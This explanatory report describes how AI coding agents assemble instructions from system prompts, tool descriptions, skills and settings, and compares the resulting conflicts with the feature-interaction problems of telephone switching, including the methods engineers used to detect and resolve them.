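# Conflicts among prompt fragments, settings and tool instructions in AI agents

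## How an agent's instructions are put together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. The model receives its instructions as text, and the user has usually written very little of it. The rest comes from the company that sells the agent, the user's employer and colleagues, and the makers of add-on tools. Ordinary software combines these pieces each time it calls the model. Each piece is a *prompt fragment*, and one that is sensible on its own can still contradict another or interfere with its effect. Telephone engineers had the same problem decades earlier with optional calling services and named it feature interaction.

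This report covers accidental conflicts between legitimate instructions. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or file that the agent will read, is a separate problem because the agent should ignore the attacker's commands. When two legitimate instructions conflict, the agent has reason to follow both.

### The pieces

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software around the model. The harness calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in its output, enforces safety limits and allocates space in the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

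The *system prompt* is the text that the product's operator places before the user's messages to set the model's behavior. The harness sends it with every call. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, a post by Breunig and a co-author, shows that changing this text can change how an agent works. They kept the model (Claude Opus 4.5) and the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but replaced its system prompt with the one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the Codex prompt, the agent studied the documentation first and then wrote its solution once. With the Claude Code prompt, it tried something, saw what broke and repaired it. Both versions solved the test problems, so scoring only whether the answers were right would have missed the difference.

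A *tool* is any action the harness can perform on request, such as running a command. The model learns what a tool does and when to use it from the *tool description*. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends writing at least three or four sentences per tool, including when the model should not use it. A tool description therefore instructs the model as well as documenting the tool. For example, Claude Code keeps its rules for committing code (saving a set of changes to a project's history) in the description of the tool that runs commands. Anthropic warns developers that these rules reach the model even if they replace the whole system prompt.

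An *MCP server* is an outside program that offers tools and instructions to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to such programs. A database server might include an instruction to put a limit on every query. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommend putting instructions like this in the system prompt, which adds an outside author's text to the operator's own.

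A *skill* is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. Anthropic's *Skills overview* describes it as a directory with a central file and any scripts that go with it. The model starts with only a list of skill names and short descriptions, and the body of a skill loads only when the model or the user calls for it. An *instruction file* (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, for example) sits in a project and holds its standing rules, such as how to run the tests, how to name things and where certain files belong. Skills and MCP servers have both become common; of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, nine support skills and eight support MCP.

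*User settings* are of two kinds, which look alike in a menu. Some only add text to the prompt, such as a language setting that adds a sentence asking for replies in Japanese. Others control the software itself. If a setting denies permission for a command, the software blocks it whatever the model decides. Anthropic says that a line in CLAUDE.md, by contrast, shapes behavior but is not "a hard enforcement layer".

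### The order in which they arrive

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the order in which Codex assembles its prompt. The prompt starts with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, followed by the tool definitions (including those from MCP servers) and the base instructions written for the particular model. Codex then adds a message about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any developer instructions from the user's configuration file, and the user's standing instructions, which it gathers from several sources and orders from general to specific. The prompt ends with a note on the current folder and then the user's request. Each message also has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, under an *instruction hierarchy* in which system text outranks developer text, which outranks the user's text.

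Claude Code follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's server puts the tool definitions before the operator's system prompt. The CLAUDE.md files come next, in a user message, ordered from rules for a whole organization to personal notes for one project. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, 7,850 tokens (units of text, mostly words or parts of words) are in place before the user types a 45-token request to fix a login bug.

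This order holds only at the start of a session. A provider can reuse earlier computation only if the new input begins exactly as the old one did, so harnesses avoid editing text that the model has already processed. Bolin explains that when a user changes the permissions mid-session, Codex leaves the old permissions message in place and adds a new one further down. The input then contains both messages, and the model has to treat the later one as replacing the earlier one.

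*Compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that work can continue, changes the agent's instructions again. Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction. According to Anthropic, rules tied to particular folders or file types are summarized with the rest of the conversation and return only when the agent next opens a matching file. The instructions in force can therefore change during a session even if nobody changes a setting.

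### Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026

Outsiders can often extract a finished system prompt from a commercial product, but that text does not show how the harness assembled it. An accidental leak of Claude Code's source code in the spring of 2026 exposed the rules for assembling its prompt. A reconstruction published that April lists every component of the system prompt and the condition for including each one.

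Some components were always there. Among them were an opening that stated what the agent is for, ground rules on tools and permissions, advice to check with the user before actions that are hard to reverse, a preference for dedicated tools over raw commands, and a ban on emojis unless the user asks for them. Others depended on the session:

| Fragment | Condition | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The user has set a preferred language | An order to reply in that language |
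| Output style | The user has chosen a style | The user's own text on role, tone and format |
| Coding guidance | Present unless a custom output style switches it off | Advice to keep changes small and avoid over-engineering |
| Memory | The automatic memory feature is configured | How to keep notes from one session to the next |
| MCP instructions | A connected server supplies some, and a mode that delivers them separately is off | The server author's text, which the harness recomputed every turn |
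| Verification agent | Both this feature and the tool for starting helper agents are on | A duty to get an independent check before reporting larger pieces of work as done |
| Token budget | The budget feature is on | An order to keep working until the user's spending target is near |

The list has 29 entries, 21 of which are conditional. One of the 21 is a marker that helps with reusing computation and never reaches the model, which leaves 20 conditional fragments of text. If a harness can include or omit each fragment independently, every additional fragment doubles the number of possible prompts, so 20 fragments allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, prompts.

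The actual number of on/off patterns is smaller, because some fragments exclude or require one another. Only a custom output style can remove the coding guidance, so that pair has 3 possible states instead of 4. The verification fragment and a fragment on research helpers both require the tool for starting helper agents, so those three fragments have 5 states instead of 8. The fragment on searching for skills requires skills to be on, so that pair has 3 states instead of 4. Two more fragments went only to Anthropic's employees, and a special mode could suppress one of them, so that pair also has 3 states. If the remaining eleven fragments switch independently, the total is 2^11 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 276,480, or 92,160 for a customer outside the company.

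Even that count understates the number of possible texts, because several components came in more than one version, and users or outside developers wrote the content of others. Counting switches therefore cannot put a limit on what the model might receive. In one case, Anthropic's employees got a section on writing for a reader who cannot see the agent's tool calls, while customers got one on being "extra concise", so the employees' daily use did not test the wording that customers had.

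The reconstruction shows one product at one date, and the system prompt has since shrunk. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for newer models in July 2026 and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Instructions for code review and verification moved into skills, and the current product puts the output style and the details of the user's machine in the conversation instead of the system prompt. The shorter system prompt probably contains fewer conflicts, but the model still receives text from as many authors as before.

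### One text, with no consistency check

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Headings and role labels mark where a fragment came from, but they are part of the same input, and no separate mechanism works out which rule takes precedence before the model starts. A compiler rejects a program that refers to something undefined, but by default nothing comparable checks the prompt fragments before they reach the model.

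Claude Code joins all the instruction files it finds, one after another, and none overrides the rest. Anthropic cautions that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". Claude Code warns at startup about instruction files that are too long, but it checks for contradictions only when the user asks for an audit. The model does the checking, rather than a fixed procedure. By default, the audit covers the user's and the project's own files, skills and output styles. That list does not include Anthropic's system prompt, the built-in tool descriptions or the instructions from MCP servers.

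The Claude Code harness normally reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md there, which prevents conflicts between two sets of project rules. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts for this test, so a programmer who adds one for personal notes stops the agent from reading the team's shared AGENTS.md unless they also change a setting.

### Four kinds of trouble

Direct contradiction is the easiest to recognize. Anthropic reports that its staff, reading transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, found single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The system prompt, the skills and the users' requests conflicted with one another. The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happened or how often the model guessed wrong.

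A rule can also depend on something that another fragment has removed. Claude Code adds CLAUDE.md and certain other texts to the conversation as "system reminders", and a sentence in its standard system prompt explains what these are. If a developer substitutes a custom prompt, that sentence is lost but the reminders still appear. Anthropic advises such developers to write a replacement, because otherwise the prompt would not indicate that the reminders come from the application and not from the user. Many of the conditions in the April list guard against this kind of failure. For example, the advice to use a particular tool for questions appears only when that tool is available.

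Prompt fragments may compete for influence over an agent's behavior or for space in its context. Most of Claude Code's prompt is guidance on programming. Anthropic notes that in an agent built for research or customer support, this guidance competes with the instructions the developer needs. This can happen even when all the guidance is correct. Fragments can also compete for space. In the forum thread *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*, a user of the coding agent Cursor complained that the agent saw skill descriptions cut off at 80 characters or no descriptions at all. According to the reply, Cursor deliberately shortens the descriptions when there are many skills, and if the list is still too long, it drops them and leaves only the file paths. Each skill a user installs can therefore make the others harder for the model to recognize, whatever its text contains.

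The last kind is interference without contradiction, in which a fragment changes behavior it was not meant to govern. Developers used to include examples of correct tool calls in their instructions, but Anthropic found that these examples narrow what its newest models try. A reviewer who compared every pair of sentences in the prompt would miss this effect, because an example of a valid call contradicts nothing. Running the model with and without the example and comparing its behavior is the way to find it.

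## Telephone features that worked alone and failed together

Before 1965, the machines that connected American telephone calls followed rules fixed in their wiring. Each circuit performed one operation, and changing that operation often meant rewiring the circuit. On May 30, 1965, AT&T opened its first commercial exchange controlled by a stored program, the No. 1 Electronic Switching System, in Succasunna, New Jersey. Its call-handling rules were stored on plug-in memory cards. Engineers wrote in the Bell Laboratories Record (1965) that they could now add a service by changing cards, and they expected to add features "almost without limit".

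Two hundred customers tried the first five optional services. One replaced long numbers with short codes, two set up conference calls, and two sent incoming calls to another telephone. McSorley and Freeman recount in AT&T's history of the machine that the governor of New Jersey made the first three-way call at the opening, adding the US Secretary of Commerce to a call with the local mayor. By 1974, 475 of these exchanges served almost 6 million lines. In *Functional Paleontology*, Antón and Potts (2000) examined fifty years of Atlanta telephone directories and found that new services came in bursts. Speed calling, three-way calling, call forwarding and call waiting all arrived there in 1980.

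At first, experienced designers could work out how a new feature would affect the old ones. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, explains that there were few features and that the company that built the exchange had usually written them. Predicting these effects became harder as features multiplied and the old code grew fragile and poorly documented. After deregulation, features from competing firms also had to run together, and the firms could not read each other's code.

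By the early 1990s the problem was slowing the industry down. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, called it "one major roadblock" to introducing features faster. Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, looked back on it as a "notorious source of runaway complexity, software bugs, cost and schedule overruns", though she gives no figures for the cost.

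### What a feature is, and what an interaction is

Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A system described by its features has the form

B + F1 + F2 + F3 + ...

where B is the base system, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever method combines them. In an AI agent, B would be the base prompt and each F a prompt fragment, and the plus sign usually means placing one text after another. A feature does nothing without a base: call waiting, for example, is useless without a telephone service.

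A *feature interaction* is any way in which one or more features influence another in determining what the whole system does. Under this definition, an interaction can be harmless.

Interactions are common even in small sets of features. Nancy Griffeth, a researcher at Bellcore, the research company that the regional telephone companies shared, examined eight ordinary features, including call waiting, three-way calling and 911. Griffeth (1996) reports in *Making a Simple Interface Complex* that 20 of the 28 possible pairs had specified interactions. Some pairs interacted in more than one way, which brought the total to 37 interactions.

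Features failed together partly because of what made them attractive. Bredereke points out in *Modular Requirements Against Feature Interaction Problems* that designers could change a system just by writing a new feature description, without editing the existing ones. Each description makes its own feature explicit, but nobody writes down the interactions that arise when the features are combined.

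### Two features for one busy line

Call waiting was the most popular of the early optional services, according to *1A Voice Storage System* (1982), a Bell Labs article. It alerts a customer to a second call during a conversation and lets her put the first caller on hold to answer it. *Call forwarding when busy* sends a caller who finds the line in use to another number. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, a review of the field, ask what happens when one customer has both:

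1. The customer is talking to a friend.
2. A client calls her.
3. The exchange finds that her line is in use. This is the condition that starts call waiting, and it is also the condition that starts forwarding.
4. If the exchange alerts her, the client's call stays on her line and forwarding does not happen. If it forwards the call, she gets no alert and cannot answer.

Each feature works correctly on a line without the other. Neither description mentions the other feature, so when a line has both, the exchange has no instruction for step 4. An engineer could sensibly decide to forward the client only if the customer ignores the alert, but somebody has to think of that rule and write it, because neither feature includes it.

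Call waiting also interferes with features that depend on a line being busy. Automatic callback lets a caller who reaches a busy line ask to be connected once the line is free. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), another Bell Labs article, notes that a caller cannot use automatic callback on a busy line with call waiting unless another caller is already waiting. Until then, the line can still accept one more call.

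### A blocked number that A reaches anyway

In the second example from Calder and colleagues, the two features are on different people's lines. A subscribes to *originating call screening*, which stops calls from A's telephone to the numbers on a list. A's list contains C. B subscribes to call forwarding when busy and has chosen C as the destination. A then calls B:

1. A dials B's number. The screening feature checks the number against A's list, does not find it there, and allows the call.
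2. The call reaches B's exchange, which finds B's line busy.
3. The forwarding feature sends the call to C.
4. C answers, and A's telephone is now connected to a number that screening should have kept it from reaching.

If each feature's specification describes the steps it must carry out, both features met their specifications. Screening must refuse a call when A dials a number on the list, but A dialed B, not C. Forwarding must send B's calls to C when B is busy, and it did. The exchange could enforce A's screening by refusing to forward the call, but then B's forwarding would fail.

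The customer with call waiting and forwarding could have noticed that she had ordered two services for the same situation. In this case, no subscriber knows enough to predict the outcome. A knows what is on the list but not where B forwards calls, B knows about the forwarding but not about A's list, and C knows only that the telephone is ringing. Engineers may not see the full interaction either. Calder and colleagues consider such interactions very difficult to detect because the features can act at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network.

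### A formal test

Calder and colleagues describe a test that many researchers have used. Suppose that feature F1, running on the basic telephone service, satisfies a property p1, and that feature F2 satisfies a property p2. Writing ⊨ for "satisfies", ⊕ for "combined with" and ∧ for "and", this is:

F1 ⊨ p1 and F2 ⊨ p2

The test asks whether the combination still has both properties:

F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ p1 ∧ p2?

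If the answer is no, the features interact.

For the busy line, let p1 be "when a call arrives during a conversation, the customer can answer it on her own telephone" and let p2 be "when a call arrives during a conversation, it goes to the other number". The client's call cannot both stay on her telephone and go to the other number, so no combination of the features satisfies both properties. A careful reader could discover this from the two properties without running any software.

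Screening is harder because the answer depends on the wording of p1. If p1 is "no call goes through if A dials C's number", the combination passes and the test finds no interaction. If p1 is "no call from A ever reaches C", the combination fails when A calls B while B is busy.

On a network without forwarding, a call reaches the number the caller dialed, so the screening feature satisfies both versions of p1. Testing it alone could not have shown that the two versions differ. The formal test catches the problem only if somebody has written down the purpose of screening, not just its steps.

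Zave gives a similar example from email. Bob writes to Alice through an anonymous remailer, a service that hides his real address from her and forwards her replies to it. He goes on vacation and turns on an automatic reply. Alice's next message reaches his real mailbox, which answers from his real address, and she learns who he is. The remailer and the automatic reply both worked correctly. Their combination is a failure only when judged against a requirement such as "Alice never learns Bob's address". That requirement comes from the purpose of the remailer, and the designer of the automatic reply had no reason to consider it.

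### Why adding a feature can make true statements false

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds another premise, a property called *monotonicity*. If features worked this way, everything true of a telephone system would stay true after engineers added a feature. No pair of features could then fail the formal test, because p1 would still hold after engineers added F2, and p2 would still hold after they added F1. When a pair does fail, adding one of the features has made a true statement about the system false.

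Adding features is *non-monotonic*, meaning that a new feature can make false something that was true of the system before. On a plain telephone, everyone who calls a busy line hears the busy tone, but not once the line has call waiting. Similarly, a call always reached the number the caller dialed until call forwarding arrived, and A's screening depended on that. Calder and colleagues credit Hugo Velthuijsen with first setting out the difficulty, and they observe that a new feature nearly always requires changing the original service. This is to be expected, since customers order a feature because they want the telephone to behave differently.

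Non-monotonicity limits what earlier tests can prove. Suppose engineers verify that screening keeps A from reaching C, and a year later their colleagues add forwarding. The earlier result no longer holds, even though the screening code has not changed. Similarly, a test of an AI agent is evidence about the set of prompt fragments present during the test, and the result may not hold after someone adds another.

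Repeating the tests for every combination soon becomes impractical. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, wrote that telecommunications companies had implemented thousands of features and that people could not effectively compare so many combinations. Researchers therefore developed tools to find interactions during design and others to resolve them during a call.

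### Eight causes

Zave lists eight common causes of feature interaction. She does not sort her examples by cause, but most of the causes clearly match one of her examples or a case that Griffeth, Calder and colleagues, or Braithwaite and Atlee discuss.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| One feature makes an exception to a more general one | A subscriber arranges to forward calls from one particular person, but a general "quiet time" feature disconnects that person first |
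| People on a call have conflicting goals | One feature shows callers' numbers, and another lets callers hide theirs |
| Several features treat the same condition | Call waiting and call forwarding both apply to a busy line |
| One feature fills a role that another refers to | A sales line picks Bob as the representative on duty. His phone is off, so his personal voice mail answers, although another representative may be free |
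| A protocol for two parties has to serve more | Carol adds a third person to a call but hears no ringing, because part of the system discards the ringing signal as an error |
| Technology changes and a feature's assumptions do not | Call waiting puts every channel on hold. This suits voice calls, but during a video call it also stops the picture when only the sound needs to pause |
| Features compete for a shared resource, such as the voice channel | A conference feature absorbs keypad tones, so a family on a joint call cannot use a travel company's menu |
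| One signal has several meanings | A brief press of the telephone's hook has one effect in call waiting and others in three-way calling |

The brief press in the last row is called a "flash", and Griffeth describes what it does in each feature. In three-way calling, the first flash gives the customer a dial tone for a new call, the second joins all three people, and a third drops the person who joined last. In call waiting, a flash switches between two callers. If a new call arrives during a three-way conversation and the customer flashes, the exchange cannot determine which of these actions the customer wants. The network's software usually avoided this ambiguity by turning one feature off while the other was in use. Customers had no way to work this out and, as Griffeth puts it, had to "learn arbitrary rules".

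Her household ran into another version of the problem. The telephone would ring, and whoever answered would hear the voice mail menu. This happened when someone had checked the messages and hung up too briefly before making another call. The exchange treated the short hang-up as a flash, kept voice mail on hold during the next call, and rang back when that call ended.

When Zave wrote her list, some engineers hoped that internet telephony would make the problem disappear. She answered "Not a chance," because the new technology would relieve only one of the eight causes, the overloaded signals. The other seven come from how people design and combine features and from what users want, so there is little reason to think they are limited to telephones. At least one already occurs in AI agents, where Cursor's skills compete for a shared resource, the space in the context window.

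### Interactions that people want

Zave's definition covers helpful interactions as well as harmful ones, and she criticizes most of the research literature for assuming that all interactions are bad. If Bob keeps a directory of nicknames for speed dialing, for example, caller identification should use it too and show "Alice" when Alice calls. Designers sometimes build one feature to interact with another, and Braithwaite and Atlee note that engineers then need to check that the features interact as intended.

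Zave's main example is again the busy line. Suppose there are several *busy treatments*, such as forwarding the call, interrupting the conversation, trying again later or offering voice mail. Each has an action, a condition that enables it and a priority. When a call reaches a busy line, the system applies only the enabled treatment with the highest priority.

A customer might enable voice mail at all times but give forwarding a higher priority during office hours. On a Tuesday morning, the system forwards a call instead of sending it to voice mail, even though voice mail should answer according to its own description. The formal test would count this as a failure, but the customer set the priorities to get this result.

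The priority rule also lets engineers add a treatment without editing the old ones. Without the rule, if the first treatment had condition E1 and engineers added a higher-priority treatment with condition E2, they would have to change E1 to "E1 and not E2". A third treatment, ranked above both, would add an exception to each. Five treatments in strict order would need ten exceptions, and engineers would have to revise every treatment ranked below each new one.

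Priorities would settle the conflict between call waiting and call forwarding, because both belong to one customer, who can say which she prefers. Priorities help less when A's screening conflicts with B's forwarding, because A and B are different customers with equally legitimate wishes, and ranking the features means deciding whose wish matters more.

Sometimes the right outcome depends on what a user meant by a setting. Zave imagines that Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If somebody calls Alice, should the call go on to Carol?

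Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, her calls should go on to Carol's telephone, because Bob is handling them and can currently be found there. But suppose Bob is the one on vacation, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is his secretary. Alice's calls should then ring at Bob's number, because she is sitting at his desk. Only calls that people dialed to Bob himself should go to Carol.

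The exchange holds the same two forwarding entries in both situations, so no rule based only on them can be right both times. The entries don't record whether Alice meant "Bob" as a person or as a place. In *Feature Disambiguation*, Zave proposed designing features that are unambiguous about users' roles and purposes. If Alice could choose between forwarding to a person and forwarding to a desk, the exchange could apply Bob's forwarding when she chose the person and ignore it when she chose the desk.

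## What telephone engineers did about it, and how well it worked

Engineers can deal with a feature interaction before a feature goes on sale or while a call is in progress. In their review, Calder and colleagues sort the research into three groups. Software engineering methods add steps to the design process or restrict how designers may combine features. Formal methods check a mathematical model of the features, usually before release. Run-time methods detect and resolve interactions in the working network.

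### Discarding the harmless combinations

Analyzing two features in detail is slow and costly, and many combinations never cause trouble, so designers tried to discard the harmless ones first. Deutsche Telekom, France Telekom, Telia and other partners made this a separate stage in P509, a project that ran from 1995 to 1997. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, list its four steps:

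1. *Preparation.* Engineers update the descriptions of the services and choose which ones to analyze.
2. *Filtering.* A quick, rough check picks out the combinations that are prone to interact.
3. *Detection.* A much more detailed analysis finds out which of those really do.
4. *Solving.* Engineers look for a solution to each problem.

P509 did not work out the filtering step in detail, so Kolberg and Magill proposed a method simple enough for a product manager to use. They describe a service by the connection the caller was trying to make, the connection that results once the service acts, and the party who triggers it. If (A, B) is a connection from A to B, call forwarding is:

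(A, B) → (A, C), triggered by B

Originating call screening, which blocks calls to listed numbers, is:

(A, B) → (A, announcement), triggered by A

A program compares two descriptions at a time, trying every way of matching the people in one with the people in the other. It flags any pair that fits at least one of six rules. One rule covers two services that start from the same connection and have the same triggering party. Call waiting and call forwarding when busy fit this rule, since both start from (A, B) and B triggers both.

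Another rule covers a service that redirects a call onto a connection that a second service blocks. For screening, one of the matchings puts C in the place of B:

(A, C) → (A, announcement), triggered by A

The program flags the pair because forwarding produces the connection (A, C), which is where this version of screening starts. This is the case in which A reached a blocked number through B's forwarding. The program finds it without being given A's list or B's forwarding number.

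Kolberg and Magill tried the method on twelve common services, which form 66 pairs. Matching up the people in different ways produced 1,026 call configurations. The program flagged 95 of them, about 9%, and they found no interactions among the ones it discarded. They chose well-known services so that they could check the answers, so the trial did not test the method on unfamiliar ones.

The descriptions also leave out time, so call waiting and automated callback look identical. Whether a flagged configuration is a fault often depends on what the customer wants. For example, someone who forwards her calls to a colleague may or may not mind if the colleague's voice mail answers them.

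Other filters removed less. Reiff-Marganiec cites one, by Masahide Nakamura and three co-authors, that eliminated about half of the possible scenarios; about 42% of the rest contained interactions. According to Calder and colleagues, filtering was the nearest thing to a shared approach in this family, and many researchers accepted that automation could only guide a thorough analysis by people.

### Fixing the order in advance

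Some designers tried to prevent bad interactions by controlling how features combine. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an architecture for this at AT&T called Distributed Feature Composition (DFC). In DFC, each feature is a separate program, and the network routes a call through a chain of these programs. Engineers set the order with precedence rules. A feature can change or absorb the signals it receives from its neighbors in the chain, and it passes them on unchanged when it has nothing to do.

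When a line is busy, the busy signal travels back along the chain from the telephone, so the feature nearest the telephone receives it first. If that feature is call forwarding, it absorbs the signal and calls the other number, so voice mail, further along the chain, never receives it. Swapping the two features would reverse the outcome without changing their code. The chain therefore provides the kind of priority that Zave wanted for busy treatments.

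A fixed order makes the outcome predictable, but the engineers who set it still have to decide which customer's wishes come first, as with A's screening and B's forwarding.

Zave wrote that AT&T Research recommended DFC. It was also one of the better-tested proposals. Of the 18 software engineering techniques that Calder and colleagues list, four, including DFC, had results on an industrial scale, nine had case studies, and five had no experiments.

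### Writing the answers into the standards

Standards bodies used a plainer method. They worked out how each service should affect the others and wrote down the answer. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* describes this as a significant task, but says engineers can do it systematically, feature by feature, if they understand the new service well. By then the CCITT, the international committee for telephone standards, was already recording the results. Its *Call forwarding supplementary services* (1988) has a clause on interactions with other services.

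Mobile telephone standards follow the same pattern. They call optional features "supplementary services", and the description of each has a clause on its interactions with the others. 3GPP's *Call Waiting (CW)*, from the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, includes these entries:

| Other service | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Unconditional call forwarding | Forwarding takes precedence over call waiting. A customer can turn it on while a call is waiting without affecting that call |
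| Call forwarding when busy | If the line cannot take another call, the network forwards the call without offering it. Otherwise it offers the call to the customer, and forwards it if she rejects it as busy |
| Call forwarding on no reply | The network offers the waiting call and forwards it if she does not respond in time |
| Barring of all incoming calls | Barring takes precedence. A customer who has turned it on cannot activate call waiting, and the network must tell her that the two are incompatible |

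The second entry resolves the busy-line conflict by splitting the condition that triggered both features in two. Either the network determines that the line is full, or the customer indicates that she is busy. During an ordinary conversation, call waiting therefore acts first, and call forwarding acts only if she turns the new call down.

Some entries specify interactions that customers would want. 3GPP's *Interaction with other supplementary services* covers the service that completes a call once a busy line becomes free. If the caller hid their number on the original call, the network must also hide it on the new one. But three of the first four entries in that clause are "No impact".

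3GPP's *Supplementary Services* saves some of this writing with a default rule that a service not mentioned in the interaction clause generally has no impact. But readers can't tell from an omission whether the experts found no interaction or never considered the pair. The method has lasted even so, and the European standards institute ETSI published a new version of a companion specification, *Call Waiting (CW) and Call Hold (HOLD) supplementary services* (2025), in October 2025.

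Interaction clauses hold information about pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. For *n* features, engineers need *n* descriptions at one per feature, but *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries at one per pair. Reiff-Marganiec mentions that Lucent advertised more than 80 features for its PathStar telephone switch. Eighty features require 80 descriptions or 3,160 pair entries, and the next feature adds one description or 80 entries. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the work, because pair data grows quadratically, not exponentially as Calder and colleagues say.

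Kolberg and Magill kept one description per service and had a program compare them. This takes less work than writing an entry for every pair of services, but the program can only report that two services might clash. A pair entry can also contain the solution, as the one for the busy line does.

### Checking a model of the system

Formal methods replace the engineer's judgment about a pair of features with a calculation. Calder and colleagues distinguish three versions. In the first, engineers write the *properties* each feature should guarantee as statements in logic, and a program checks them for contradictions. In the second, they describe each feature's *behavior* as a set of states and the steps between them, and the program checks for general faults, such as a deadlock, in which nothing can proceed, or a state that allows two different next steps. The third uses both descriptions and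 applies the formal test introduced earlier, which checks whether the combined behavior still has every feature's properties.

Calder and colleagues think that checking behavior alone may be better than checking properties at revealing unpredicted interactions, because the faults it checks for are not tied to one feature's purpose. But it can miss cases where a feature fails to do its job. For example, when A reaches a blocked number through B's forwarding, the block has failed, but the call connects normally and nothing deadlocks.

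The main practical obstacle is *state explosion*. To check a model completely, a program has to examine every state the system can reach, and each added telephone or feature multiplies the number of possible states. If a telephone can be in 10 states and each customer has two features with 5 states each, one customer has up to 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 combined states. Four customers have up to 250^4, or about 3.9 billion, and five have up to 250^5, or almost a trillion.

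Most researchers therefore examined only selected behaviors. Of the ten approaches in the review that use both properties and behavior, only one, by Muffy Calder and Alice Miller, checked a whole model. According to Reiff-Marganiec, they did this for four users with two features. Some researchers used symmetry to reduce the number of states to check. For instance, if two customers have identical features, swapping them produces a state that needs no separate check.

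The models' level of detail also caused problems. A model with too little detail may not specify what a feature leaves unchanged, and one with too much may produce false alarms. Robert Hall reduced the false alarms by separating a feature's foreground, the behavior it is meant to add, from the background behavior around it. Many apparent conflicts were between one feature's foreground and another's background.

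Even a complete check applies only to the model. Engineers often had to build the model from old software whose documentation was missing or wrong, so features in the real exchange could interact in ways that those in the model did not. Writing the model was still useful in itself. Many researchers reported that it forced them to state assumptions that the original descriptions left ambiguous.

### Deciding during the call

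Run-time methods work on the network itself, which avoids the gap between model and network. The most common design adds a *feature manager*, a program that sits between the features and the rest of the system and can intercept, delay or block messages. Early managers used tables of feature pairs to look up whether a second feature could start while the first was active. Simon Tsang and Evan Magill replaced the tables with one record per feature. They ran each feature alone in a test environment and stored a "signature" of its behavior.

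Dave Marples and Magill built a manager that needed no prior information about the features. It uses an idea from transaction processing, the technique by which a database makes a group of changes provisionally and then keeps or undoes all of them. Marples, Magill and Smith (1995), in *An Infrastructure for Feature Interaction Resolution in a Multiple Service Environment*, had features propose responses to an event, which the manager could accept or reject. Reiff-Marganiec describes the later version:

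1. Engineers wrap each feature, and the old telephone software, in a "cocoon". This is a small program that relays messages to the feature and can copy it or return it to an earlier state. The feature's own code stays the same.
2. When an event occurs, such as a call to a busy line, the manager tells every cocoon to save a copy and then sends the event to all the features.
3. The manager collects the responses. If there are none, the call proceeds as usual. If more than one feature tries to handle the event, the manager assumes that they interact.
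4. It feeds one response back to copies of the features, collects whatever they do next, and continues until nothing responds. The resulting sequence is one possible outcome.
5. It rolls the features back to the saved state and tries the next response. Repeating this builds a tree in which each branch is a possible outcome.
6. Once a branch has been selected, the manager commits it by sending the corresponding messages to the real telephones.

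If a customer has both call waiting and call forwarding, one branch begins with an alert on her line and another with a call to the forwarding number. Her telephone makes no sound while the manager explores these branches.

Accounts differ on how the system selects a branch. Calder and colleagues describe a simple order of precedence. Reiff-Marganiec also uses that phrase, but in his detailed account the network operator chooses by hand the first time, and the system stores the decision and applies it whenever the same interaction recurs. The program in his own thesis automates the choice. It removes duplicate outcomes, keeps those that satisfy the most features, and uses priorities to choose among the ones that remain.

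Marples and Magill's method has three limits. It does not catch cases in which one feature hides an event from another, because the second feature then never responds. It also needs a single point through which every message passes, which a company's private switchboard has but the public network does not. Finally, the manager must be able to undo whatever the features did during the trial. An AI agent could try alternative edits to a file this way, but it could not take back a sent email.

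In *negotiation*, the other main run-time approach, programs representing each feature exchange proposals until they find one that all of them can accept. In Nancy Griffeth and Hugo Velthuijsen's system, a separate negotiator could suggest solutions based on past cases. Other researchers had the programs write to a shared "blackboard", a method that the manufacturer Mitel used in its MediaPath product. In a variant, each program rates possible actions from 0 to 100, and the system carries out the highest-rated one. All these schemes require features to communicate, which the telephone network of the time hardly allowed. Their designers must also still specify which goals conflict.

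### Why ending the call was often good enough

Many run-time methods resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this choice. A single call is very cheap, so ending it at worst annoys the people involved. Searching for a better outcome takes processing time while the callers wait, and the result may still confuse them. A manager that observes features only from outside also has little information to base a choice on. The methods with prior knowledge of the features produced the best resolutions.

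The argument assumes that the caller can safely try again and that ending the call leaves nothing half done. The first assumption fails for an emergency call. The second often fails for an AI agent, because an agent that stops halfway through changing a set of files may leave the project worse than before.

### The verdict in 2002

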